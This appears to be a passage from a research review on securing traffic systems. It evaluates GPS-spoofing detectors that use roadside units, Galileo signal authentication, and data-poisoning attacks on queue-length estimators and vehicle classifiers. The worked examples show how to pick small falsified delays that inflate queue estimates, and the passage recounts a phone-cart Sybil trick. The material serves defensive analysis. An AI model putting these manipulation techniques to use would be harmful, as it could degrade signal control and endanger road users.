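| Isolation Forest with RSU data | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.42 |

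With RSU data, the Isolation Forest caught 84 per cent of the false readings in the attack with a growing offset, and about three-quarters of its alarms were correct. CUSUM did fairly well against the constant offset but worse than any other detector against the growing one. Wang attributes the poor result to CUSUM's dependence on all earlier readings, which makes it slow to react when an attack starts with small offsets.

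The results on the 15 recorded paths are less favourable to the forest:

| Detector | F1, constant offset | F1, growing offset | Precision | Recall | Lag (readings) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 6 | 2.02 |
| CUSUM | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 16 | 1.19 |
| One-class SVM, no RSU data | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 6 | 1.90 |
| One-class SVM with RSU data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.17 |
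| Isolation Forest with RSU data | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.17 |

Here the forest missed a third of the false readings in the growing attack, and its first alarm came no sooner than the chi-squared test's. The delay is not very serious, since the offset is still only about 1.5 metres after six seconds. The measured lag can also make a detector look faster than it is, because an alarm triggered by noise early in an attack counts as a detection. In the earlier one-dimensional example, which had no noise, the chi-squared test took 43 seconds to react to the growing offset, so its short average lags here are probably due in large part to chance.

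Wang suggests that recall fell because GPS readings on the recorded paths are noisier. But the toolbox generated the GPS readings for both sets with the same default settings, so any extra noise would have to come from the recorded paths, which are themselves GPS readings that the test treats as true positions. If so, the test design may have caused part of the drop, though this is hard to tell with only 15 vehicles.

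False alarms look more troublesome. Most of the trips were shorter than 2 kilometres, which takes 144 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, so a 20-second attack fills a large part of a trip. On a 2-kilometre trip, a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.76 correspond to about 17 correct alarms during the attack and 5 false ones among the 124 genuine readings. At the same rate, a car on a road without attackers would get about 150 false alarms an hour, each causing an unnecessary reset.

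### What the roadside data contribute

Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the new features, not the learning method. Comparing the two versions of the SVM partly tests this. Against the growing offset on simulated paths, F1 rises from 0.48 for the SVM without RSU data to 0.72 for the SVM with them, and to 0.78 for the forest. The RSU features therefore account for 0.24 of the 0.30 gain. On recorded paths, they account for 0.24 of the 0.28 gain.

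The conclusion is weaker for the constant offset on recorded paths. In that test, the RSU features raise F1 from 0.64 to 0.80, and switching from an SVM to a forest raises it to 0.93, a gain nearly as large. The study doesn't test a forest without RSU data, which would have completed the comparison.

It also leaves out a filter with RSU resets but no spoofing detector. This matters for the most striking result, the drop in position error from around 5 metres to less than half a metre. At the standard spacing, RSUs reset the filter along two-thirds of the road, so a car would be accurate most of the time even if its detector never worked.

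Judging by the published figures, the detector seems to have little influence on the position error. On recorded paths, the forest caught every false reading in the constant-offset attack but only 67 per cent in the growing attack, yet the position error was 0.17 metres in both cases. On simulated paths, it caught 99 and 84 per cent respectively, and the errors were 0.43 and 0.42 metres.

The false readings alone also can't easily explain the large errors of the three detectors without RSU data. In the one-dimensional example, a filter with no defence would follow the growing offset for 20 seconds and then recover. Over a two-minute trip, that attack would add a root mean square error of about 0.8 metres, and the constant offset would add about 1.5 metres. On simulated paths, the three detectors had errors of 4.6 to 5.7 metres. CUSUM had the smallest error of the three in both sets, even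 though it caught the fewest false readings in the growing attack.

A likely explanation is that these detectors add position errors themselves, because whenever they reject a GPS reading, false or genuine, the car has to rely on dead reckoning. In one of Wang's simulated trips, the chi-squared test and CUSUM kept reporting an attack for about 10 and 15 seconds, respectively, after it had ended. RSU resets would correct much of this error even without attack detection.

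The detector still matters in the gaps between RSUs, where the growing attack could put the example car 3.2 metres off after 20 seconds, enough to reach the oncoming lane. An average over the whole trip doesn't show this peak. To measure how much the detector helps, a test would have to report the largest error in each gap, with and without detection.

### How far apart the roadside units can be

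Each simulated RSU has a range of 500 metres, so when the units are 1,000 metres apart, the car is always within range of one. The dead-reckoned benchmark is therefore tested only at the wider spacings.

| Paths | RSU spacing (m) | Gap in coverage (m) | F1, constant offset | F1, growing offset | Recall, growing offset | Position error, growing offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | none | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
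| Simulated | 1,500 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Recorded | 1,500 | 500 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Recorded | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Even with unbroken RSU coverage, 17 per cent of the growing attack's false readings go undetected. The first offsets are smaller than ordinary GPS noise, so extra RSUs can't expose them. The extra RSUs can still keep the car's position accurate, with an error of 0.10 metres. On simulated paths, recall stays the same when the spacing between RSUs widens to 1,500 metres, but drops seriously at 2,000 metres.

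Wang's dissertation adds a result for a spacing of 3,000 metres, based on recorded paths because only 5 per cent of the simulated trips were long enough. Compared with the recorded result for 1,500 metres, F1 is only slightly lower, but the position error more than doubles. The 3,000-metre spacing seems to work better than 2,000 metres only because the 2,000-metre result comes from simulated trips. The tests provide little evidence about long drives past widely spaced RSUs, since even among the recorded trips just 20 per cent were longer than 3,000 metres.

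Wang also grouped the attacks by the time since the car had last received RSU data. F1 fell as this time increased, as expected of a benchmark that drifts. But the groups stop at 15 seconds, less than half the time a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs to cross a 500-metre gap. It is therefore unknown how well the check works in the second half of such a gap, where drift is worst.

F1 was slightly lower on highways than on local streets. Wang attributes this to dead reckoning being harder at high speed, though a fast car also crosses a gap sooner. Wang concludes that authorities should adapt the spacing to the road.

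### Ranging accuracy and the alarm threshold

Wang and colleagues varied two more settings on the simulated paths, with RSUs 1,500 metres apart. The first is the standard deviation of the RSU-based position. The second, called contamination, is the share of the training data that the Isolation Forest treats as anomalous. Raising the contamination makes the detector more sensitive.

| Setting | Value | F1, constant offset | F1, growing offset | Precision, growing offset | Recall, growing offset | Position error, growing offset (m) |
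|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSU position noise (m) | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues write that the most accurate ranging improves detection of the growing attack, but F1 with that ranging is 0.77, compared with 0.78 at the standard setting. Ranging more accurate than 0.25 metres seems to bring no benefit, probably because GPS noise dominates the comparison. At 0.5 metres the detector catches more false readings but also raises many more false alarms.

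The trend matters because real ranging may well be worse than anything in the table. In the simulations that *Sidelink Positioning* reviews, direct radio links needed 100 megahertz of spectrum and perfectly synchronised clocks to match the noisiest benchmark here, with 95 per cent of positions within 1 metre. That share fell to 75 per cent with 40 megahertz and 32 per cent with 20 megahertz. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026), a review of radio technology for connected vehicles, gives an accuracy of 1 to 2 metres for the timing method that Wi-Fi has included since 2016. A newer Wi-Fi standard should be accurate to less than a metre, and the latest V2X version of Wi-Fi already includes some of its procedures. A test with errors of 1 to 2 metres would be more useful than another with errors of centimetres.

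Wang and colleagues set contamination at about 0.2 to balance missed attacks against false alarms. The usual software for Isolation Forests places the alarm threshold so that this share of the training readings falls beyond it. If the training drives contain no attacks, as the study describes, one in five ordinary readings counts as anomalous. That would be several times the false-alarm rate estimated above. An authority would want a much lower setting for daily use and would have to accept lower recall.

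In the same rows, the detector's recall improves from 0.65 to 0.86 as contamination rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the position error also grows, from 0.35 to 0.45 metres. The extra false alarms apparently reduce accuracy more than the extra detections improve it.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Wang and colleagues used RSUs partly because they considered cryptographic protection of civilian GPS "very costly and impractical". Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has since introduced such protection. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a digital signature to the data that each satellite broadcasts, so a receiver can confirm that the data came from Galileo. OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

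The cost to users has been modest, as the European Space Agency's (ESA) *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) notes that many receivers need only new software. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck or bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph, the device that records driving times, that supports OSNMA. ESA also took test vehicles to Jammertest, a yearly exercise in Norway where the authorities broadcast real interference, and receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from falsified ones.

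A receiver calculates its position from the data in the satellite's message and the time the signal took to arrive, but OSNMA authenticates only the data. An attacker who replays genuine signals with a delay can change the apparent travel time while the signature remains valid. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) cites a demonstration of a replay attack on a receiver with OSNMA.

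Jamming can interfere with the authentication too. Researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during a real jamming event. Their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but authentication failed for some of them although nobody was spoofing (RNTF, *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming*, 2026). A car therefore can't treat failed authentication as proof of spoofing. If it discards every unauthenticated signal, a jammer can deprive it of its position, but if it accepts them, a spoofer can get false signals accepted during jamming.

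Galileo's next step is the Signal Authentication Service, which is meant to protect the signal travel times. The satellites encrypt one of their ranging signals, and receivers check it with codes downloaded over the internet, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours. Receivers at Jammertest and in the Netherlands computed their positions from it, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes this as the first civilian position with authentication of both the data and the ranging. The agencies plan to validate the service in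 2027, before they declare it operational.

The new service will authenticate a signal only once every 30 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in that time, and an attack of average length in Wang and colleagues' tests could begin and end between two checks. RSUs can check a position every second but, unlike the service, work only where someone has installed them.

GPS is further behind. Its proposed authentication scheme, Chimera, is one of the experiments on a US Air Force test satellite. *GNSS FC Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) mentions an adapted version as a proposal for a future civilian service. Galileo's operators intend to extend OSNMA to authenticate the data GPS satellites broadcast, too. Calling satellite authentication "impractical" was therefore too pessimistic in general, but it is still impractical for a driver who relies on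 GPS alone.

### Checks that need no roadside units

A vehicle can also compare GPS with its own sensors, which costs the road authority nothing. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) does this with data from real drives in a commercially available car, to which the researchers added simulated attacks. It sets the alarm threshold at the largest disagreement between GPS and the in-vehicle sensors. This keeps false alarms down, but an attacker can shift the GPS position by as much as the ordinary error without triggering an alarm.

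*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) addresses a related weakness. A skilled spoofer can keep the false path consistent with the car's real movements and the road network, so comparing positions and speeds does not reveal the attack. The method therefore compares manoeuvres, looking for mismatches such as GPS implying a turn while the camera and vehicle sensors indicate that the car is going straight. This suits attacks that send a car along a false route, but it seems less suited to the growing offset, which moves the reported position by about a lane's width in 20 seconds and need not imply any manoeuvre.

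Phones have fewer ways than cars to detect false satellite signals, although traffic models depend on phones for travel times. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many published checks need detailed signal data that ordinary phones don't provide. Android has given apps access to some raw satellite measurements since 2016, which allows simpler checks. Phones can also pick up false signals by accident. At a navigation conference in 2017, someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly, and many phones within about 10 metres locked onto it and reported the wrong date or time.

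V2X equipment is no better protected by default. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026) tested spoofing attacks on real vehicle and roadside units made by Commsignia. The attacks degraded the service, and the equipment did not detect them. A roadside unit's coordinates should therefore come from a survey and stay fixed. If the unit took them from its own satellite receiver, a spoofer could falsify the benchmark along with the car's position.

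*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes the recent method most similar to the RSU check. It compares satellite positions with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile-phone networks, and can add data from the device's motion sensors. The benchmark is rougher than an RSU would be, but the method needs no new roadside equipment. Like Wang and colleagues, Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker falsifies only the satellite signals.

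The study is particularly useful because it tests both simulated and real attacks. The simulations apply the FusionRipper attack to six urban drives, using an artificial network modelled on real transmitter locations. For the real attacks, the researchers mounted four Android phones behind a car's windscreen at Jammertest in 2024, where the phones received counterfeit signals at speeds of up to 90 kilometres an hour. The results below are for network positions alone, without motion sensors.

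| | Simulated attacks, city | Real attacks, Jammertest |
|---|---|---|
| False positions caught, at 5 to 15 per cent false alarms | 81 to 96% | 36 to 54% |
| Median error of the satellite position under attack (m) | 22 | 170 |
| Median error of the replacement position (m) | 1.6 | 31 |

Detection at Jammertest was about half as good as in the simulation, even though the attacks moved the position much further. Liu and Papadimitratos counted a position as false only if it was more than 10 metres from the truth, so the test did not include lane-width offsets. Motion sensors improved detection by up to 32 per cent at Jammertest and by at most 7 per cent in the simulation.

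Besides the real spoofing, the phones had poorer sensors than the automated car in the simulation, and the village where the exercise takes place has few transmitters. Network positions typically arrived only every 3 to 10 seconds, and over some long stretches there were none. The drop therefore resembles the effect of wider RSU spacing, since in both cases the check works less well when benchmark positions are sparse. The drop is also a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' figures, which come entirely from simulated signals.

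None of these field tests used an RSU as the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues leave a trial with real spoofing and real RSUs to future research. Jammertest would be a suitable place for one, since the Norwegian authorities launch hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks there in one week each September (ESA, *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, 2026). With a few portable RSUs beside the test road, researchers could measure how accurate the benchmark is with real radio signals and how far a car can drive past the last RSU before the check stops working.

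## How queues are estimated from vehicle travel times, and how false data misleads the estimate

A false satellite position mainly endangers the car that uses it. But when a road authority pools travel times from many cars, a few false reports can distort the queue estimate used to set the signal for everyone at the intersection.

*Real time queue length estimation for signalized intersections using travel times* (Ban, Hao and Sun, 2011) shows how to estimate the queue at a traffic signal from the travel times of a sample of vehicles. The method suits intersections without detectors, which are common. According to *Towards Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Knowledge Extraction Using Mobile Sensing* (Ban and Gruteser, 2012), over 95 per cent of New York City's 12,225 signals ran on fixed timings, and most of those had no detector.

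### Virtual trip lines

A virtual trip line is a line across the road that exists only as coordinates stored in a phone or car. The estimator needs one line upstream of the intersection and one downstream. The device tracks its position by GPS and reports only while it is between the two lines. The travel time is the difference between the two crossing times, and the delay is the travel time minus the time the same drive would take on an empty road.

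The lines limit what the authority learns about each driver. *Privacy protection method for fine-grained urban traffic modeling using mobile sensors* (Sun, Zan and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment in which researchers used a week of anonymous GPS traces to find the homes of 85 per cent of 65 drivers. Sun and colleagues therefore want to prevent anyone from linking a car's record at one intersection to its record at another.

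Virtual lines and unlinkable records both make falsification harder to notice. No equipment at a virtual line confirms that a car crossed it, so the reliability of the crossing time depends entirely on the device's GPS and software. If the authority can't link a device's records, it can't tell that the device keeps sending odd times.

### From delays to a queue

A car that arrives just as the light turns red waits for the whole red period. Later arrivals have less red time left, but they must also wait for the cars ahead to move off. If cars arrive at an even rate, the delay falls in a straight line over the cycle. It reaches zero for the first car that arrives after the back of the queue has started moving. Ban, Hao and Sun call that car's arrival time the Queue Rear No-delay Arrival Time. At the next red, the delay jumps up again.

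The software first groups the sampled cars into signal cycles by looking for those jumps. It then fits a line to the delays in each cycle:

delay = b + w·t

Here t is the arrival time, b the delay at the start of red and w the slope, which is negative. The line reaches zero at t = −b/w, and Wang treats the queue length as proportional to that time.

The method needs a fairly large sample. Hao, Ban and colleagues (2012), in *Signal Timing Estimation Using Sample Intersection Travel Times*, obtained promising results for the related task of inferring signal timings when at least 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles reported. They also concede that vehicles may not arrive evenly. For example, cars released by the previous signal tend to arrive in bunches. Genuine delays therefore scatter around the line, which can hide small falsifications.

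### One cycle with invented numbers

Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds, a car arrives every 4 seconds, and one car leaves the queue every 2 seconds once the light turns green. The drive between the trip lines takes 20 seconds on an empty road. Five cars report their travel times, and for simplicity, their delays lie exactly on a line. Each car's arrival time is the number of seconds from the start of red to when it would reach the stop line if nothing delayed it.

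| Arrival (s) | Travel time (s) | Delay (s) | Queue estimate if this delay is 3 s longer (cars) | Queue estimate if it is 3 s shorter (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 28 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| 16 | 42 | 22 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 28 | 36 | 16 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| 52 | 24 | 4 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The fitted line is 30 − 0.5t, which reaches zero after 60 seconds. If a car arrives every 4 seconds, 15 cars have joined the queue by then.

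In each of the last two columns, one of the five reports is false. Adding 3 seconds to the last car's delay flattens the line to a slope of −0.45 and raises the estimate to 16.2 cars. The same change to the middle car's delay lifts the line without tilting it and adds only 0.3 cars to the estimate. Changes near either end of the queue generally affect the estimate more because they tilt the line.

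One false report has little effect on the estimate here, but several can reinforce each other. If an attacker can change each of the five delays by up to 3 seconds, the estimate can reach 18.9 cars, an error of 26 per cent.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, turn the search for the most damaging small changes into a mathematical problem with two levels. For the queue, it is essentially this:

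- Outer problem: choose data x that maximise |Q(x) − Q(x̄)|, subject to |x − x̄| ≤ δ.
- Inner problem: Q(x) comes from the line that minimises Σ(b + w·tᵢ − dᵢ)², subject to ρ₁ ≤ w ≤ ρ₂.

As before, x̄ is the clean data and δ is the largest change the attacker allows. The data x consists of the arrival times tᵢ and delays dᵢ. The attacker solves the outer problem. The authority's software solves the inner one by refitting the line to whatever data it receives, so the attacker has to anticipate how the fitted line will change.

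To stay plausible, the false data must also show cars crossing both trip lines in their original order, with a minimum gap between cars. The limits ρ₁ and ρ₂ keep the slope within a realistic range, since a line that is too flat or too steep would imply that the queue discharges at an impossible rate.

In the example, suppose a plausibility limit keeps the slope between −0.6 and −0.4. The largest estimate the attacker can produce with 3-second changes then falls only from 18.9 to 18.1 cars, so most of the error the attacker can cause remains.

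### Why ordinary gradients fail

The usual way to solve such a problem is to compute a gradient, the rate at which the result changes as each data point changes. The attacker changes the data slightly in the most effective direction, refits the line, and repeats. This works as long as the result changes smoothly with the data, but a limit on the line's slope creates corners, where the rate of change jumps.

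Suppose the attacker in the example has taken 3 seconds off the first car's delay and added 3 to the last car's. The slope is now exactly −0.4, the flattest the software allows, and the estimate is 17 cars. Taking another second off the first car's delay can now only move the line down, which reduces the estimate to 16.9. Without the limit, the same change would flatten the line further and raise the estimate to 17.3. Adding a second to the first car's delay instead also reduces the estimate, to 16.7, because it makes the line steeper again.

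The first car's delay is therefore at a peak with a sharp corner, where the rate of change differs on each side. A method that ignores the limit would keep lowering this delay and undo some of its progress.

A semi-derivative is a rate of change in one chosen direction. At the corner, the estimate falls by about 0.29 cars for each second added to the first car's delay and by about 0.13 cars for each second taken off. Both semi-derivatives exist, although the gradient does not. Wang and colleagues find them by replacing the estimator near its current solution with a simpler problem that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The solution to this problem shows how the fitted line responds to a small change in a given direction.

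The limit also changes which falsifications work best. Before the slope reaches it, the attacker would lower delays near the front of the queue and raise those near the back. When the slope has just reached the limit, adding a second to the last car's delay still raises the estimate, to 17.1 cars, because the line moves up without tilting. The best fit without the limit would now be flatter than −0.4, so a further small change to any one delay leaves the slope at its limit. While the slope stays there, only raising delays helps the attacker, and raising any car's delay by the same amount has the same effect.

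### How far a bounded change can move the answer

Lipschitz continuity puts a ceiling on the damage. A model has this property around the clean data if some finite number K satisfies

|S(x) − S(x̄)| ≤ K·|x − x̄|

for all data x near x̄, where S is the model's solution. In plain terms, the answer can move at most K times as far as the data. In the example without slope limits, K = 1.3 cars per second works for changes of up to 3 seconds per delay, so such an attack can't shift the estimate by more than 3.9 cars.

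Wang and colleagues prove that the fitted line in the queue model is Lipschitz continuous. Their proof requires the active constraints to be independent, which holds because the slope can't be at its upper and lower limits at once. It also requires the sampled cars to have different arrival times, because no unique line fits cars that all arrived together.

The property guarantees only that K is finite, and K can be large. Suppose the five cars in the example had all arrived between 22 and 34 seconds after the start of red, with accurate delays. Adding 3 seconds to the last car's delay would then raise the estimate from 15 to 20.8 cars, compared with 16.2 when the cars were spread out. The ceiling depends on which vehicles report, so an authority would need to recalculate it every cycle.

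Wang and colleagues suggest using this analysis when designing models, to find and repair those that react too strongly to small changes in the data. In their deliberately bad example, a regression with an unrealistic negative penalty term, moving one data point by 1 changes the slope from 1,960 to −206. Repairing such a model would prevent extreme errors, but an attacker could still cause moderate errors even in a well-behaved model.

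### Experiments on queues and vehicle types

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on travel times from a real intersection, the same data Ban, Hao and Sun used. Random noise barely affected the queue estimate, so an attacker has to choose the changes carefully to do damage. The semi-derivative attack altered one data point at a time and refitted the line after each change.

At first, an improved gradient method did as well as the semi-derivative attack. Once the slope reached its limit at the 13th step, the semi-derivative attack did better, although it also slowed down. At around the 17th step, the gradient method started to reduce the error it had caused, as in the worked example.

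The researchers also simulated an intersection where an adaptive controller sets the green times from estimated queues. They falsified the data for one approach and measured the total delay to traffic:

| Traffic demand | Increase in total delay |
|---|---|
| Low | none |
| Medium | 8% |
| High | 15% |

When demand was low, there was no queue, so the estimate could not misjudge one. The effect was largest when the intersection had the least spare capacity, but even then it fell far short of gridlock. These figures are for one simulated intersection and one type of controller, and other controllers may react differently.

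The second target was a support vector machine that uses GPS data to separate cars from trucks, drawing a boundary based on how much a vehicle's acceleration and deceleration vary. On clean data, the weights of these two features were −11.2 and −2.5, so acceleration counted for more than four times as much as deceleration. The attacker aimed to make the weights equal, and slight changes to six data points shifted the boundary enough to do so. The gradient method stopped after a few steps without reliably approaching the goal.

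This experiment measures the change in weights. Wang and colleagues expect a wrong boundary to harm traffic management, but they don't measure that harm.

Another version of the attack added invented vehicles instead of altering real ones. It needed nine new points to reach its goal, while an earlier method called MaxLoss needed only four. However, ordinary anomaly detectors caught all of the MaxLoss points and none of the nine, which lay close to the genuine data.

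### Steering a model towards a chosen result

Maximising an error doesn't give the attacker control over the outcome. For example, someone who wants a longer green on a particular approach needs the queue estimate there to be too high, and preferably by a certain amount. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that steer a model towards a solution the attacker has chosen in advance.

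They test the method on a support vector machine that detects lane changes from a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The clean data comes from a well-known set of vehicle paths recorded on the US-101 freeway. On this data, the detector has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.93, and the two features have weights of −7.64 and −13.34. Slightly changing four data points made the weights equal. They again report the change in weights but not how many lane changes the detector missed as a result.

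The study's main contribution is a convergence theorem. Let G be the squared distance between the current model and the attacker's target. After each step,

G(next) ≤ (1 − σ/L)·G(current)

where σ and L are the smallest and largest curvature of G as the data change. If σ/L is 0.1, for instance, each step removes at least a tenth of G, and after 20 steps at most 12 per cent remains. The model gets ever closer to the target, though the theorem doesn't promise that it arrives after a fixed number of steps.

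The guarantee applies only to an attainable target, meaning one that some permitted change to the data would produce. In the worked example, an attacker who can change delays by at most 3 seconds cannot produce a queue estimate of 40 cars, so the theorem doesn't apply to that target.

The theorem also requires G to be strongly convex in the data, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction as the data vary and has a single lowest point. Wang and colleagues state that a squared distance satisfies this, but that is true when the model's parameters vary, not when the data do. In the worked example, changing the first three delays by +1, −2 and +1 seconds leaves the fitted line unchanged, so many sets of data produce the same line and G has no single lowest point.

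The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the queue estimator. A similar result might hold under a weaker condition, but the study doesn't prove one. The theorem also assumes that each step follows the best direction across all the data, whereas the tested attack moves one point at a time. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will always work, although the experiments show that it can.

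### What an attacker would need to know and control

The 2024 and 2025 studies both assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model and all its data. The survey by Wang and colleagues contrasts this with black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about them. A black-box attacker can build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real one, or can learn by sending inputs and observing the results. White-box results are useful as a worst case, but the two studies don't test how much damage an attacker who knows less could do.

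Full knowledge is a particularly strong assumption for live queue estimates, because the best change to one car's delay depends on the delays of the others, some of which may not have been reported yet. If phones report as they cross the downstream line, the attacker has to falsify the first cars' times before knowing the last cars' times. An attacker who has compromised the channel that carries all the reports could hold them back until the cycle is complete, but someone with a single phone could not. In the worked example, one phone could shift the estimate by at most 1.2 cars with a 3-second change.

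A classifier trained on stored records is easier to attack in this respect, because the attacker can take as long as necessary to find the right changes, and their effect lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data. However, the attacker must be able to alter the records or add to them.

Cruder falsification requires much less access and knowledge. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published *Google Maps Hacks*, a performance in which he pulled a handcart of 99 second-hand phones along a street. Google Maps showed a traffic jam there and turned the street from green to red. Weckert did not have to break into Google's systems or know how its traffic model worked.

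The phones were genuine devices reporting their real positions and speeds, so digital signatures on the reports would not have exposed the trick. The inference that the phones were in 99 slow-moving cars was false. In effect, this was a Sybil attack that used real phones to imitate vehicles that did not exist.

The performance is good evidence that crowdsourced traffic data can mislead a navigation service, but weaker evidence for the attacks in the two studies. Weckert used a large number of phones in a handcart to fake an obvious jam, whereas those attacks shift an estimate by making small changes to a few reports. A loop detector under the street would have easily exposed the fake jam, because it would have registered no queue of cars. The same detector would have more difficulty exposing a queue estimate that is three or four cars too long.

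## Checking queue estimates against wired loop detectors

To show that a queue estimate is only a few cars too long, a benchmark must be similarly precise. In the 2023 dissertation, Wang converts loop detector readings into a queue length and compares it with the estimate from travel times. The check worked only moderately well on a simulated intersection. A year later, in a short conference abstract, Wang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection with what appears to be much the same method. The result a road authority should expect depends on how much error each step can tolerate.

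### A queue length from a single coil

Counting the cars that enter a stretch of road and subtracting those that leave gives the length of a queue only until the queue reaches the upstream loop detector. A car then stands on the detector, and the cars that stop behind it aren't counted. Liu and Wu (2012) note in *Estimating and Measuring Arterial Travel Time and Delay* that measuring a longer queue requires another detector at the entrance to the road section, which most sections lack.

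Liu, Wu and colleagues (2009) avoid the problem in *Real-time queue length estimation for congested signalized intersections* by measuring how the queue discharges instead of how it builds up. Wang uses their method for the benchmark because it can handle queues that extend beyond the coil. It needs the signal's record of red and green times, plus the coil's measurements of how long each vehicle covers it (the occupancy time) and the time gap between one vehicle and the next.

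At the intersection in the earlier queue example, the light is red for 30 seconds, a car arrives every 4 seconds, and one car leaves every 2 seconds once the light is green. Suppose each queued car takes up 7 metres, the coil lies under the sixth place in the queue, 35 metres back, and cars drive at 14 metres a second as soon as they start moving. A passing car then covers the coil for about half a second.

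| Seconds since the start of red | What happens at the coil |
|---|---|
| 21.5 | The sixth car stops on the coil |
| 39.5 | The sixth car moves off, after 18 seconds |
| 41.5 to 57.5 | Nine more cars cross, one every 2 seconds |
| 61.5 | The next car crosses after a gap of 4 seconds |

Cars leaving a queue follow each other closely, so the longer gap after the car that crossed at 57.5 seconds shows that it was the last in the queue. The next car arrived too late to join. The queue therefore contained 15 cars, six up to the coil and nine behind it, although the coil could not count those nine as they arrived.

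The same calculation works with distances. When the light turns green, cars start one after another, so a "discharge wave" travels backwards through the queue. The time between the sixth car's departure, t_B, and the last queued car's crossing, t_C, covers two journeys. The wave travels from the coil to the back of the queue, and then the last car drives from there to the coil. This gives

L = d + (t_C − t_B) / (1/w + 1/v)

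where d is the distance from the stop line to the coil, w the speed of the wave and v the speed of the cars. With w at 4.7 metres a second, the last car stood 98 metres back, which is the fifteenth place.

The estimate depends on finding the right moment for t_C. If the software treated the car at 61.5 seconds as part of the queue, the estimate would rise to 17 cars. Such mistakes are more likely in heavy traffic, where new cars may arrive almost as closely spaced as those leaving the queue, so the gap between cars hardly changes.

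Even without mistakes, the queue estimates from the coil and the phones may differ because they don't measure quite the same thing. Liu and Wu explain that the 2009 method estimates the standing queue, the cars that have stopped. The travel-time method identifies the first car with no delay, so it also includes cars that slow down without stopping. A constant difference would do little harm, since a detector trained on ordinary cycles would learn to account for it, but a difference that varies with traffic would look like noise and could hide an attack.

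The position of the coil matters too. In *Real-time Queue Length Estimation Applying Shockwave Theory at Urban Signalized Intersections*, Horváth and Tettamanti (2021) simulated a 313-metre road with coils every 10 metres and compared each coil's occupancy with the true queue. The correlation was highest (0.9) slightly upstream of the middle and lowest (0.6) at the exit. Their method infers the queue from occupancy differently, so these figures don't apply directly to the benchmark described here, but they suggest that a coil at the stop line, where many authorities already have one, may be a poor choice for checking queue lengths.

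### One cycle under attack

Suppose five of the 15 cars report their delays, and an attacker adds 6 seconds to the last two. The right-hand column gives each report's residual, which is its distance from the line fitted to all five reports.

| Arrival (s) | True delay (s) | Reported delay (s) | Residual (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 28 | +1.2 |
| 16 | 22 | 22 | −0.6 |
| 28 | 16 | 16 | −2.4 |
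| 40 | 10 | 16 | +1.8 |
| 52 | 4 | 10 | 0.0 |

The false reports flatten the line, which now reaches zero after 81 seconds instead of 60. The travel-time estimate rises to 20.1 cars, while the coil still gives 15, so the discrepancy is 15 − 20.1 = −5.1 cars.

The Isolation Forest takes this value and those of the two previous cycles as input. If the previous values were −1.1 and 0.8, the input is (−5.1, 0.8, −1.1). Wang chose a three-cycle window using validation data and notes that a wider window would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

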